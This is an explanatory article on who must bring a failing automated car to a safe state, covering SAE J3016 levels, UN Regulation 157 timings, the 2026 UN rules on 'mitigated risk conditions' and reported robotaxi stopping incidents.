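# Who must bring a failing autonomous system to a safe state: cars, trains, ships, drones and AI agents

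## What are a fallback duty and a minimal risk condition?

When an automated car, train, ship or drone breaks down or meets conditions its makers did not build it for, a person or machine must bring it to a state in which little further harm is likely. Engineers call this response the fallback. The fallback duty is the obligation to carry it out, and industries assign it to different people and machines.

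A car is driving itself along a motorway when one of its radar sensors fails. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that perform the whole driving task, can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The engineering association SAE International includes a short version of this case in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. There the ADS alerts the person in the driver's seat, slows the car and keeps driving for several seconds while that person takes over. A car built to manage without human help would instead leave the traffic lanes and stop.

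Five questions bring out how an industry handles such a case:

1. Who notices the failure? An ADS can detect a dead radar. It may not be monitoring the suspension, and a person in the car may feel a broken part there first.
2. Who must act? The duty could fall on the person in the driver's seat, on the ADS or on somebody in a distant control room.
3. How long do they have? In the radar case SAE International allows "several seconds" and gives no exact figure.
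4. What end state counts as success? The end state is whatever the fallback leaves behind: a car parked on the shoulder, a car standing in its lane, or a car back under a person's control.
5. Who may end it? Somebody has to decide when a stopped car may move again.

The same questions apply to an AI agent, a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools. A tool call is one such action on an outside system, such as a payment, a file change or an email. Stopping an agent differs from stopping a car because an agent that stops between two tool calls can leave money withdrawn from one account but not yet paid into another.

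### The definitions in J3016

J3016 is a voluntary vocabulary and imposes no requirements. It assigns roles based on what a system's designers expect each party to do, regardless of what that party actually does. If the design relies on the person in the driver's seat to take over, that person still holds the role after falling asleep. The role becomes a duty in the ordinary sense only when a law, regulation or contract makes it one.

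The dynamic driving task is all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. SAE International divides it into six parts: steering, accelerating and braking, watching the surroundings, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres, and making the vehicle noticeable with lights, horn and signals. It does not include deciding whether, when or where to travel.

Two kinds of event trigger the fallback. One is a failure, such as the radar failure, that prevents the automation from doing its part of the driving task reliably and on a sustained basis. The other is an exit from the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions, such as roads, weather and speed, in which the makers designed the system to work. A person who responds may either take over the driving or bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition, while an ADS that performs the fallback has to reach a minimal risk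 condition.

This means that a successful fallback is different for people and machines. Suppose an ADS built for motorway traffic jams comes upon a crash scene it cannot handle. The person takes over, steers around the wreckage and drives on. That is a complete fallback, although the car never stopped or reached a minimal risk condition. In a separate 2022 vocabulary from ISO, the international standards body, quoted in FAME's *Driving automation fallback* (2025), the person's fallback is to perform the driving task, and quickly reaching a minimal risk condition is one way to do so.

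A minimal risk condition (MRC), in the 2021 wording, is a "stable, stopped condition" that a user or an ADS may bring about at the end of the fallback. It is meant to reduce the risk of a crash when the trip cannot or should not continue. The vehicle reaches this condition through a minimal risk manoeuvre, for which ISO set minimum requirements in *Intelligent transport systems* (2024).

The words "stable, stopped" were added in 2021. The previous edition, SAE International's *J3016 201806* (2018), defined a minimal risk condition merely as "a condition", which left room to argue that a car creeping along at low speed had already reached one. The 2021 wording rules out that reading, which the drafters probably never intended, since both editions describe such slow travel, the "limp-home mode", as something an ADS may do during the fallback and before the end state.

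The definition of a minimal risk condition does not settle how much risk may remain. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, complained in *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) that the definition then in force contained no acceptance criteria for any given situation. The complaint still holds, because the current definition requires only an aim of reducing the risk of a crash and does not specify by how much. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022), proposed ranking the possible end states, from a stop in an active traffic lane up to one outside a hospital emergency department.

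Standards also differ on who brings about the minimal risk condition. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) compared several of them in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. Under J3016, a user or an automated driving system (ADS) brings it about. The definition in ISO 21448, a road-vehicle safety standard, does not specify an actor. In the technical report ISO/TR 4804, the minimal risk manoeuvre is a capability of the automated system.

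These terms are still changing. A revision of the joint ISO and SAE text began in August 2023, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted two regulations on automated driving in June 2026, according to the motoring federation FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026). The forum's drafters have turned to a more modest term, "mitigated risk condition". One late amendment, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft proposal to amend WP.29/2026/139 (GTR)*, replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in a table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition".

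### Why driving and falling back are separate abilities

SAE International treats performing the driving task, performing the fallback and achieving a minimal risk condition as separate functions, so a system that can drive a car may not be able to bring it safely to a stop.

The fallback begins when an automated driving system (ADS) loses something it relied on to drive. A system that was following its lane with every sensor working must now use fewer sensors to do things that ordinary cruising does not involve, such as judging whether the shoulder is clear, crossing to it, stopping and staying stopped. An ADS that can do this only where there is an empty shoulder beside it cannot guarantee the fallback, so a person must stay ready to take over. Whether a person must stay ready is one of the things that separate the SAE levels of automation.

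The fallback also needs its own resources. If the main power supply fails in stop-and-go traffic, the car may exhaust its reserve battery before it reaches the side of the road. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium therefore recommended that a car capable of about 120 km/h always keep enough power to brake to a controlled stop, and be able to stay still afterwards without power.

Remote operation shows the separation most clearly. Brettin and colleagues describe an automated car that reaches a construction site outside its ODD and calls a remote operator, who guides it through. Partway through, the radio connection degrades and the operator can no longer control the car properly. The ADS was not designed for construction sites, so it may be unable to carry out a proper minimal risk manoeuvre. They propose letting such a car operate only where it can perform a minimal risk manoeuvre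 by itself, using a system dedicated to that purpose, however good the connection is.

A dedicated stopping system of that sort is the reverse case, because it can perform a fallback but could not complete an ordinary trip.

The fallback can also fail, either because a total loss of power or computing disables the ADS or because a person ignores the request to take over. The vehicle may then have a last resort, which J3016 calls a failure mitigation strategy, that brings it to a controlled stop wherever it is. SAE International does not consider this part of the fallback or count the result as a minimal risk condition. If two cars stopped in the same position on the same road, one halted by its ADS and the other by the last-resort function, only the first would be in a minimal risk condition. Because the term depends partly on how the vehicle came to a stop, it is an awkward measure of how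 safe the vehicle is now.

### Fail-safe, fail-degraded and fail-operational

What a fallback can achieve depends on how designers have prepared the system for faults. Engineers describe this preparation with three common labels, which they use loosely. Stolte, Ackermann and colleagues (2021), in *A Taxonomy to Unify Fault Tolerance Regimes for Automotive Systems*, surveyed the automotive literature and found many publications that use the labels without defining them, and others whose definitions conflict. Some writers use "fail-operational" for a system that keeps full function after a fault, while others use it for one that keeps only enough function to reach a safe stop.

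Their own definitions use four criteria, in order: whether a fault is present, whether the system can keep a safe state, whether it still provides its function, and whether its performance is at least nominal, meaning what one expects of a system without faults. They write *f* for a combination of faults, *p*ₐ for available performance and *p*ₙ for nominal performance. The quantity *o(f)* is 1 if the system is in a safe state and provides its function, 0 if it is in a safe state but does not provide its function, and −1 otherwise.

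| Label | Behaviour under the fault combination *f* | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Fail-operational | Keeps working at nominal performance or better | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ ≥ *p*ₙ |
| Fail-degraded | Keeps working safely, below nominal performance | *o(f)* = 1 and *p*ₐ < *p*ₙ |
| Fail-safe | Ceases its function and moves to a defined condition that keeps it safe | *o(f)* = 0 |
| Fail-unsafe | Cannot keep a safe state | *o(f)* = −1 |

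An engine that lets the driver continue at reduced speed after a fault is fail-degraded. Whether a component's way of failing is safe for the whole machine depends on the machine's other parts. For example, an electronic steering system may have two motors, A and B. When motor A develops a fault, it switches itself to zero torque, so that it no longer steers but does not resist motor B. Motor A by itself is fail-safe. The steering system is fail-operational if motor B can supply the full range of torque the car needs, and fail-degraded if motor B can supply less than that but still enough to drive safely. If motor B is too weak even for that, the same orderly shutdown of motor A could leave the car fail-unsafe.

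The labels also apply only to particular faults, so a buyer learns little from the label "fail-safe" unless the maker names the faults it covers. Stolte and colleagues attach each label to a system under a given combination of faults, because a car that copes with a dead radar may not cope with a dead radar and a flat backup battery. Ten distinct faults can combine in 1,023 ways. Car developers regularly assume that only one fault occurs at a time, but a single combination they have not covered invalidates a label given to the whole system.

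### A minimal risk condition need not be a safe state

All of these labels depend on the idea of a safe state, which Stolte and colleagues define as a state in which a system poses no unreasonable risk. This definition assumes a threshold below which people accept the risk and above which the system is unsafe. Risk here combines the probability of harm with its severity. They take the term "harm" from the car-safety standard ISO 26262, where it means injury to people or damage to their health. It excludes damage to property or reputation, so most of what an AI agent could do wrong with a payment or a file would not count as harm.

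Standards have differed on whether a safe state is the same as a minimal risk condition. A draft of ISO 21448 equated the two, while ISO/TR 4804 kept them apart. Stolte and colleagues also keep them apart, because a minimal risk condition is the state that the vehicle's safety mechanisms actually bring about in response to an event. That state may be the best one within reach and still carry more risk than people accept. For example, a car that loses power in a tunnel with no shoulder can do no better than stop in the path of traffic.

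There is some evidence that coming to a stop does not by itself make the risk acceptable. Brettin and colleagues describe an earlier study in which several of them simulated a remotely driven car that loses its connection on an urban road and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking force and the following driver's reaction time, and judged the strategy unsafe under their assumptions. The study covered only one manoeuvre in one setting.

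A car can also be in a safe state without being in a minimal risk condition. A car with no faults driving in normal traffic is in a safe state, but a minimal risk condition requires it to be stopped. Whether a stopped car is in a safe state depends heavily on its surroundings, since other road users may have to notice it and adapt.

A system must also stay in its safe state. Under some of the definitions that Stolte and colleagues collected, a fail-safe system may leave that state only after a further measure, such as an external reset. Otherwise, a car could stop correctly and then set off again with its radar still dead. The comparison should therefore cover who may end the safe state as well as who must bring the system to it.

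## Who must bring a car to a safe state, and how long do they have?

The driver has the fallback duty in a car at low levels of automation, and the automated driving system (ADS) has it at high levels. SAE International defines six levels, from Level 0 (no driving automation) to Level 5 (full automation). The table covers Levels 1 to 5.

| SAE level | What the automation does | Who performs the fallback |
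|---|---|---|
| 1 | Steers or controls speed, but not both | The driver, who is doing the rest of the driving |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | The driver, who is supervising the system |
| 3 | Performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain (ODD) | The fallback-ready user, after an alert or an evident failure |
| 4 | Performs the whole driving task within its ODD | The ADS |
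| 5 | Performs the whole driving task wherever a human driver could | The ADS |

At Levels 1 and 2, the driver gets no grace period. Suppose a Level 1 feature is steering the car and the camera that detects the lane markings fails. The feature shows a message on the centre console and switches off at the same moment, and the driver has to steer immediately. This works only because the driver is supposed to be watching the road and the feature the whole time.

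A level describes a feature, not a whole car, so who has the fallback duty can change during a trip. A person who drives onto a motorway and switches on a Level 4 motorway feature becomes a passenger, with no fallback duty, until they take the wheel again at the exit. With a Level 3 feature, they would be the fallback-ready user for that stretch.

A Level 4 car may still prompt the person in the driver's seat to take over, for example as it nears the edge of its ODD. That person is free to ignore the prompt, because the ADS can bring the car to a minimal risk condition by itself. The ADS may also delay handing over control when a passenger demands it, whereas a Level 3 system has to disengage immediately when the user tells it to.

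### What Level 3 requires of a person

The fallback-ready user need not watch the road, but they must be qualified and able to drive. They must also be receptive to a request to intervene, which is an alert from the ADS that they should promptly perform the fallback, and to an evident vehicle failure, whether or not an alert comes with it.

Receptivity requires less of a person than monitoring does. SAE International compares receptivity to hearing a fire alarm, which a person can notice without having monitored it. A driver using Level 1 cruise control has to keep checking the road and the gap to the car in front, and must not wait for an alert.

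Two of its examples show how much a user should notice. If a front tyre bursts in stop-and-go traffic, the user should feel the car pull to one side and move it onto the shoulder. If the glass falls out of a door mirror while the car is on a fast-moving motorway, the user has no duty to notice, since the loss is not apparent to them and does not affect how the ADS drives.

A Level 3 ADS monitors its own performance, and the user must respond to evident failures elsewhere in the vehicle. Nobody clearly has the duty to notice a failure that the ADS does not detect and that a person reading a book would not feel, such as a sticking brake that pulls the car only slightly to the left. A Level 2 driver should notice this because they are supervising, and a Level 4 system has to detect it by itself.

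After issuing a request to intervene, a Level 3 ADS must be able to keep driving for at least the "several seconds" in the radar example. J3016 adds only that the request should be timely and that the ADS should disengage "an appropriate time" afterwards, which leaves carmakers and regulators to set the exact time.

The ADS also determines when that time starts. A motorway feature that needs visible lane lines may keep driving through a short stretch of worn paint by using its map or following the car ahead. It issues a request only if the lines are not visible for longer.

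A Level 3 feature that can pull over by itself only where the shoulder is clear is still Level 3, because the level depends on what the ADS can guarantee throughout its ODD. If it could pull over on 95 of every 100 kilometres of its permitted route, it would still need a person for the other five. That person cannot know in advance where a failure will happen, so they have to stay receptive for all 100.

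Since 2021 the vocabulary has also allowed the fallback-ready user to be outside the car, provided they can be receptive to evident failures as well as to requests. That is demanding for someone in an office, who cannot feel a tyre burst and needs the car to transmit some equivalent signal.

### When both the user and the ADS fail

The vehicle, not the ADS, performs the last-resort stop, or failure mitigation strategy. SAE International reserves it for two cases: a "prolonged failure" of a Level 3 user to respond, and an event so catastrophic that the ADS can no longer control the car's motion. J3016 does not define how long "prolonged" is, and a car need not have this function.

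The stopping function may also be less separate from the ADS in hardware than it is by definition. SAE International notes that an ADS may share components, such as a processing module, with other vehicle systems. If the stopping function runs on the same module as the ADS, one fault could disable both. A carmaker that relies on this function to handle total failures therefore has to show that it would survive them.

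Some Level 2 cars brake to a halt if the driver stops showing signs of supervising. The result looks the same from outside, but SAE International reserves the term for features that do not require supervision. A Level 2 driver never hands over the driving task, so a driver who stops supervising has neglected a duty.

### What UN Regulation 157 requires

J3016 describes roles, and type-approval law turns some of them into requirements that a carmaker must meet before it can sell a car. *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) does this for automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car on roads that have a physical barrier between directions and no pedestrians or cyclists. When the regulation took effect in January 2021, it limited these systems to 60 km/h. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the limit to 130 km/h. Above 60 km/h, the system must also be able to change lanes during a minimal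 risk manoeuvre.

These systems correspond to Level 3, since they rely on a driver who is available to take over. The regulation's name for the request to intervene is a transition demand. When the system must issue one depends on the cause:

- For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, it must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver does nothing.
- For an unplanned event, such as roadworks or bad weather, it must come as soon as the system detects the event.
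- For a failure that prevents the system from meeting the regulation, it must come immediately on detection.

The system then keeps driving. It may slow the car but normally may not stop it unless traffic requires a stop. The warning must escalate within four seconds and, if the car is moving, include something the driver can feel, such as a vibration or a brief jolt of the brakes. Any film or game on the car's own displays must disappear as soon as the demand begins.

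If the driver still does not respond, the system must begin a minimal risk manoeuvre, "earliest 10 s after the start of the transition demand". This minimum protects the driver from a manoeuvre that starts too soon, but the paragraph sets no latest start time.

The system may begin the manoeuvre without waiting if the failure is severe, such as a loss of the car's power supply, a brake failure or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. Carmakers must declare which failures they treat as severe. A single failed sensor does not count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation, so the driver in the radar example would normally get the full ten seconds.

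During the manoeuvre, the system must aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s². It may brake harder very briefly to get the driver's attention, or throughout a severe failure. The hazard lights come on at the start. If the car has to change lanes to reach a better stopping place, it normally waits at least three seconds first. The manoeuvre ends when the driver deactivates the system or the car stops.

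Regulation 157 goes further than SAE J3016 by requiring the lane keeping system itself to stop the car if the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over. Under J3016, that stop may belong to a separate vehicle function, which a Level 3 car might not have. Meeting the regulation does not automatically make a system Level 4, because a severe failure may leave it unable to meet all the requirements. In that case, the regulation requires only that the system aim to return control safely to the driver.

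United Nations Regulation 157 also requires the car to check that the driver is available to take over, whereas J3016 merely assumes that the user is receptive. Under the regulation, the system must issue a transition demand if the driver leaves the seat for more than one second or unbuckles the seat belt. It must also have detected at least two signs that the driver is available, such as blinking, deliberate head movement or use of the controls, each within the last 30 seconds. Otherwise it must warn the driver and, if the warning continues for 15 seconds, issue a transition demand.

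None of these signs shows that the driver is looking at the road, so the availability check is close to a legal test of receptivity. The test is stricter when the driver takes over. If the driver takes hold of the wheel in response to the demand, the system hands back control once it confirms that they are attentive, for example because they are looking ahead or in the mirrors. The driver can also take over by steering, or by holding the wheel while braking or accelerating. Pressing the brake pedal alone overrides the system's speed control but does not switch the system off.

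Regulation 157 governs the approval of vehicles, so its requirements apply to the manufacturer. National traffic rules, which the regulation does not change, determine whether a driver breaks the law by ignoring a transition demand.

### A worked example at motorway speed

Suppose a car is travelling at 130 km/h (36.1 m/s) when its system issues a transition demand, and the driver does not respond. If the car holds its speed *v* for a waiting time *t* and then brakes at a rate *a*, it travels *vt* + *v*²/(2*a*) before stopping and takes *t* + *v*/*a* to do so.

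At constant speed, the car covers about 361 m in the ten seconds after the first warning. Braking at 4 m/s² takes another 163 m and 9 seconds, so the car stops about 524 m and 19 seconds after that warning. The second warning stage is due within four seconds of the first, so the car may have travelled 144 m before it begins.

The next table varies the case. Its totals come from unrounded figures.

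| Case | Wait | Braking at 4 m/s² | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130 km/h, constant speed during the wait | 361 m in 10 s | 163 m in 9.0 s | 524 m in 19.0 s |
| 130 km/h, slowing steadily to 80 km/h during the wait | 292 m in 10 s | 62 m in 5.6 s | 353 m in 15.6 s |
| 60 km/h, constant speed during the wait | 167 m in 10 s | 35 m in 4.2 s | 201 m in 14.2 s |
| 130 km/h, severe failure with no wait | None | 163 m in 9.0 s | 163 m in 9.0 s |

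Slowing down during the wait shortens the distance by about a third and still gives the driver the same ten seconds. The figures exclude any lane change and are based on full braking from the first instant. A system may brake more gently, but it will then need more room.

If the ODD ends at a motorway exit and the car holds 130 km/h, it must start the transition demand at least 524 m before the exit.

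An unexpected obstacle may leave far less room. If the system detects a blocked lane 250 m ahead, the car would reach it in about seven seconds, before the driver's ten seconds were up. To stop in time at 4 m/s², the car must start braking within about 2.4 seconds. Regulation 157 makes the system responsible for this and requires it to be able to stop behind a blocked lane at any speed it is allowed to drive. The ten-second wait is acceptable only because the system keeps responding to traffic in the meantime.

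If the driver silently loses consciousness, the car may travel for much longer than the ten-second minimum for a transition demand with nobody able to take over. The signs that the driver is available may take 30 seconds to lapse, the first warning may last 15 seconds and the transition demand adds at least ten. A system that used all of the permitted detection time could drive for 55 seconds, or about 2 km at 130 km/h, before it began to brake for the final stop. A system that tracks the driver's eyes closely could react much sooner.

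### Cars with no fallback user

When no person has to stay ready to take over, the vehicle must bring itself to a safe state without waiting for one. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles used within a predefined area, on a fixed route between hubs, or for automated valet parking. The automated driving system must be able to anticipate leaving its operational design domain, and must perform a minimal risk manoeuvre when it reaches the boundary or when a failure prevents it from driving. As in Regulation 157, it must aim to brake at no more than 4.0 m/s² unless the failure is severe.

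Passengers must have a way to request a stop, and an operator in the vehicle or at a remote site may have one too. The European Commission specifies that neither kind of operator may drive the vehicle in that role, and that the ADS keeps performing the driving task. Some of these vehicles also have a driver's seat and a manual mode, but they may switch between manual and automated driving only at a standstill, which avoids the Level 3 problem of handing over a moving car.

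*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) added requirements for valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year for that use. The speed limit in automated parking is 30 km/h. A car braking at 4 m/s² from that speed stops in about 9 m and two seconds. If the system detects misuse or damage to the car, it must go directly to a minimal risk condition. A car park operator may have tasks under the operating manual, but the manufacturer alone is responsible for compliance with the parking requirements, even if another company operates the service.

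Since 2021, Germany's Road Traffic Act has provided for a technical supervisor, a human who can deactivate a driverless vehicle and approve manoeuvres for it. The vehicle's own system still performs the fallback. *Automated vehicles* (2026), which compares European and national rules, matches the "technical equipment" in German regulations to the ADS in EU rules, which must recognise its own malfunctions and limits and be able to reach a minimal risk condition. The supervisor's role is closer to that of the EU's remote operator than to that of a Level 3 user, who has to take over driving.

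When no person is there to take over, a time limit still applies to the handover between the main driving system and its backup. ISO 26262, the car-safety standard, uses a fault-tolerant time interval, which is roughly the time between a fault and the harm it could lead to if no safety mechanism acts. If a car's steering computer fails in a bend, that interval may be a second or less.

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) proposes a measure for this handover called transferability. The existing standard rates controllability, which reflects how likely a driver is to react successfully. Transferability is the corresponding probability that the system carries out its own fallback, in time and without creating new hazards. The proposal writes it as

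*T* = 𝒯(*o*, *f*, *s*, *m*, *τ*),

where *o* is the part of the ODD, *f* the kind of fault, *s* the traffic scene at that moment, *m* the type of minimal risk manoeuvre and *τ* the fault-tolerant time interval. A carmaker would have to state all five with any success rate it claimed. A 99% success rate on a dry, empty motorway would then not count as evidence about a wet road in heavy traffic. For each test the proposal records how long the system took to detect the fault, start the fallback and reach the minimal risk condition, as well as where the car stopped.

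The interval makes more sense as a limit on the transfer to the backup, with a separate limit on the stop that follows. Read literally, the definition requires the car to reach a minimal risk condition or safe state within the interval, but a car at 130 km/h needs nine seconds to stop at 4 m/s², which is far longer than the interval for many faults.

### The 2026 UN rules

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted Global Technical Regulation 26 and UN Regulation 185, which both cover automated driving more broadly than Regulation 157 does. Regulation 185 covers cars, buses, lorries and some light vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, *Automated Driving Systems*, 2026).

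These rules divide automated features into those with a fallback user, to whom the ADS may transfer control, and those without one, for which the ADS must perform the fallback itself. The division broadly follows the line between SAE Levels 3 and 4, but it lets a regulator ask a carmaker more directly who is supposed to act.

The new rules rely less on fixed numbers than Regulation 157 does. According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), they depend more on the carmaker's safety management, its safety case (a documented argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough) and monitoring of cars in use than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The law firm Sidley's *A new global milestone for autonomous vehicles* (2026) found no objective, quantitative performance requirements in the March 2026 draft of the Global Technical Regulation.

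If that holds for the warning time, a carmaker will have to justify how long it gives a fallback user. The limits could then suit the situation better, since ten seconds may be generous in a traffic jam but short for someone who has to put down a laptop and understand a complex junction. Warning times could also differ between cars, and their quality would depend on how rigorously authorities examine each safety case.

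Late in the drafting, a May 2026 amendment, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), added a deceleration of 4 m/s² to two table entries on fallback to a "mitigated risk condition", the new rules' term for the end state. This matches the braking figure in Regulation 157 and the EU rules.

Regulation 185 is not in force as of early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent the draft to the treaty's parties on 30 July. They have six months to object, and the regulation will count as adopted unless more than one-fifth of them do. It would enter into force on the day it is adopted, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reported in June that the new rules would probably take effect in about a month, but the treaty procedure for Regulation 185 takes longer than that.

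The Global Technical Regulation works differently, because each country must still bring it into national law after the forum votes to establish it. According to *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), by the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, countries that signed the underlying agreement should start the process of adopting all or part of the text, and any country that decides it cannot must explain why in writing. China's representative told the drafting group in January that its national regulation builds on the draft and adds more detailed provisions. Carmakers could therefore face different fallback requirements in countries that voted for the same text.

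## Is a car that has stopped in a safe state?

Under J3016, a car that has stopped in a lane of moving traffic can be in a minimal risk condition. Bryant Walker Smith disputes this in his essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, where he also proposed ranking the possible end states. A car that returns to a maintenance depot after a fault raises no difficulty, but the least ambitious end states do, especially a stop in an active lane.

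J3016 allows the characteristics of a minimal risk condition to vary with the failure, the operational design domain (ODD) and the conditions at the time. If a failure leaves the automated driving system (ADS) unable to find the shoulder, a stop in the lane may therefore qualify. Smith argues that this flexibility erases the line between Levels 3 and 4:

1. A Level 4 ADS must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A Level 3 ADS need not, which is why a person has to stay ready.
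2. Suppose that the minimal risk condition is whatever state a particular ADS can reach in its current circumstances.
3. An ADS that can stop only in its own lane then reaches its minimal risk condition every time it stops there.
4. Any ADS that reliably stops the car when the person does not take over is therefore Level 4.
5. The usual example of a Level 3 feature does exactly this. It stops the car if nobody responds, but does not consistently move it to the shoulder. Level 3 is then an empty category.

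The problem arises in practice with the 60 km/h lane keeping systems under UN Regulation 157. These systems rely on a driver, but step 4 would classify them as Level 4 because they stop the car in its lane if the driver does not respond.

A defender of J3016 could reply that a feature's level depends on what its designers intended, not on what it does when the user fails to respond. This would keep Level 3 as a separate category but make the levels less informative. Two cars could behave identically after every failure and still have different levels, and the buyer of a Level 4 car could be sure only that it will stop somewhere.

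### The attainable and the expected condition

Smith would keep the term "minimal risk condition" and define two versions of it. The attainable minimal risk condition is the state the car can reach given the constraints in the ADS, the rest of the vehicle and the driving environment. The expected minimal risk condition is the state it should reach given the same constraints except those in the ADS. Three cases, each involving a Level 4 feature, show where the two differ.

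| Event | What keeps the car from the shoulder | Attainable condition | Expected condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| The driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic | The rest of the vehicle | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| A blizzard or crash makes a narrow road impassable | The environment | Stop in the lane | Stop in the lane |
| The car hits a deer and the ADS loses critical sensors | The ADS | Stop in the lane | Stop on the shoulder |

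In all three cases the car stops in the lane, turns on its hazard lights and calls for help. In the first two, a fully working ADS could not have done better. In the third, the car could still drive to the shoulder, but the ADS cannot detect whether the way is clear. Stopping in the lane may be the best the ADS can do, but Smith still counts it as an ADS failure.

A human driver blinded in the same collision might also stop in the lane, and nobody would call that a design fault. Smith answers that engineers can design an ADS to cope with the loss of a sensor, but they cannot redesign people. He wants to call such failures what they are, but he does not think every one deserves blame, since safety engineering assumes that some failures will happen.

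The expected condition also sets a minimum standard. A car that cannot finish its trip should stop outside the active lanes unless the environment or some part of the vehicle other than the automated driving system prevents it. Poor design does not lower this standard. If the main power supply fails and the car cannot reach the shoulder because the carmaker left out an adequate backup, the car still fails the standard.

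Level 3 then has a clear meaning again, because the expected condition is the same at Levels 3 and 4, but the user has to achieve it at Level 3 and the ADS at Level 4. The attainable condition is still useful for describing what a Level 3 car will do if its user never responds.

Smith himself raises a serious objection to his proposal, which is that the line between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle is hard to draw. A brake actuator, the part that applies the brakes, could belong to either. It might count as part of the vehicle because ordinary cars have one too, but that test fails for a vehicle designed from the start for automation, whose systems are all closely integrated. Smith replies that J3016 already relies on the same line, because it treats the last-resort stop as a function of the vehicle and not of the ADS.

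That reply shows that the problem existed before the proposal, though the proposal makes it matter more. If an actuator fails and the car stops in its lane, the stop meets the expected condition only if the actuator counts as part of the vehicle rather than the ADS. A carmaker that decided for itself which parts belong to each could improve its record by assigning more of them to the vehicle. Someone other than the carmaker would have to make that decision, or at least check it.

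### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

The UN rules of June 2026 call the end state a "mitigated risk condition" rather than a "minimal risk condition". "Minimal" suggests that no available state carries less risk, but the definitions in J3016 and the British standards body's *Minimal risk condition* (BSI, 2023) require only that the car reduce the risk. "Mitigated" fits those definitions better, but like them it sets no limit on the remaining risk.

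The rules also specify when a car must fall back, but not how it should do so or where it should end up, according to a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The proposal concerned a companion document meant to help carmakers and authorities interpret the rules. Under it, they would expect the car to be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and possibly its hazard lights flashing. The proposal's examples of end states include stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, exiting the highway and reaching the nearest parking spot.

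Under the proposed guidance, the way a car reaches its end state is expected to vary with the situation and with "system capabilities". This is close to what Smith calls the attainable condition, because a less capable system may do less. It need not leave Level 3 without any features, however, because the UN rules separate features by whether they have a fallback user, so the end state does not have to distinguish them.

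The drafters also had to decide when a carmaker must report that a car failed to reach a mitigated risk condition. In April 2026 SAE International argued that a car which stops in an unsafe place has still reached one. According to the submission summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the regulation does not require a report in that case and does not define an unsafe stopping place. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records that SAE also proposed guidance that month that features with and without a fallback user must both aim to stop in a safe location after leaving the ODD. The two positions are compatible because the guidance concerns the car's aim and the reporting argument concerns the result. A car that aims for the shoulder but stops in the lane could meet the guidance without the carmaker having to report a failure.

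A July revision of the guidance removed the provisions on the chosen stopping place, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It added a different example of failure, in which the ADS does not reach a safe state in the way the carmaker's safety case describes. The car is therefore judged mainly against the carmaker's own plan. If the plan provides for a stop in the lane and the authority accepts it, a car that stops there has done what it should. The drafters put off the harder case, in which the stopping place may have contributed to a later collision with the stationary car.

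The guidance is not yet final. In September 2026 the working party on automated vehicles sent the revised text to the UN's vehicle-rules forum, which is due to consider it in November and may adopt it in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Several governments also want to change the regulations. GlobalAutoRegs lists a Canadian proposal from September that would replace "end states" with "possible vehicle resting positions" and give a stop in the lane, on the shoulder and in a parking spot as examples. It would also require the ADS to select a mitigated risk condition as well as attempt to reach one, which implies some comparison of the options. A British paper from the same month treats how to define the condition and how to assess its risk as open questions. The group that will take up these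 questions first meets on 7 December 2026, and its draft amendments are due by January 2029.

### How stopping can do harm

The case against treating every stop as safe rests partly on what has happened on city streets. Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, compiled a table of 11 reports from news coverage and public records between 2022 and 2026. Some of them describe cars that stopped without hitting anything and still caused trouble:

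- In 2023 San Francisco's transport agency reported that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in travel lanes, blocking buses, light rail and streetcars.
- In the same year about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the city's North Beach neighbourhood. They stood clustered in the travel lanes of its narrow streets and could not move out of the way.
- In Austin, Texas, several automated cars pulled over during severe weather in 2024, as their makers intended, but stopped where they partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.
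- In 2026 an automated car in Austin reportedly stopped in the road near the scene of a fatal shooting and obstructed an ambulance crew.

The 2024 Austin case is a problem for any rule that simply prefers pulling over, because those cars did pull over. The ambulance case raises a different problem, because J3016 defines the minimal risk condition by the risk of a crash, and a car that delays an ambulance without endangering anyone in traffic could meet that definition. The British definition is broader because it refers to "a collision or other loss".

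Tandon and colleagues trace the problem to the assumption, underlying the minimal risk condition, that the surroundings can adapt to a stationary or slow vehicle. They want cars that can recognise a police officer's gestures, follow spoken instructions and accept remote guidance from a person. This would help most at emergency scenes, where someone is present to instruct the car. It would have helped little in North Beach because the cars there could not move at all.

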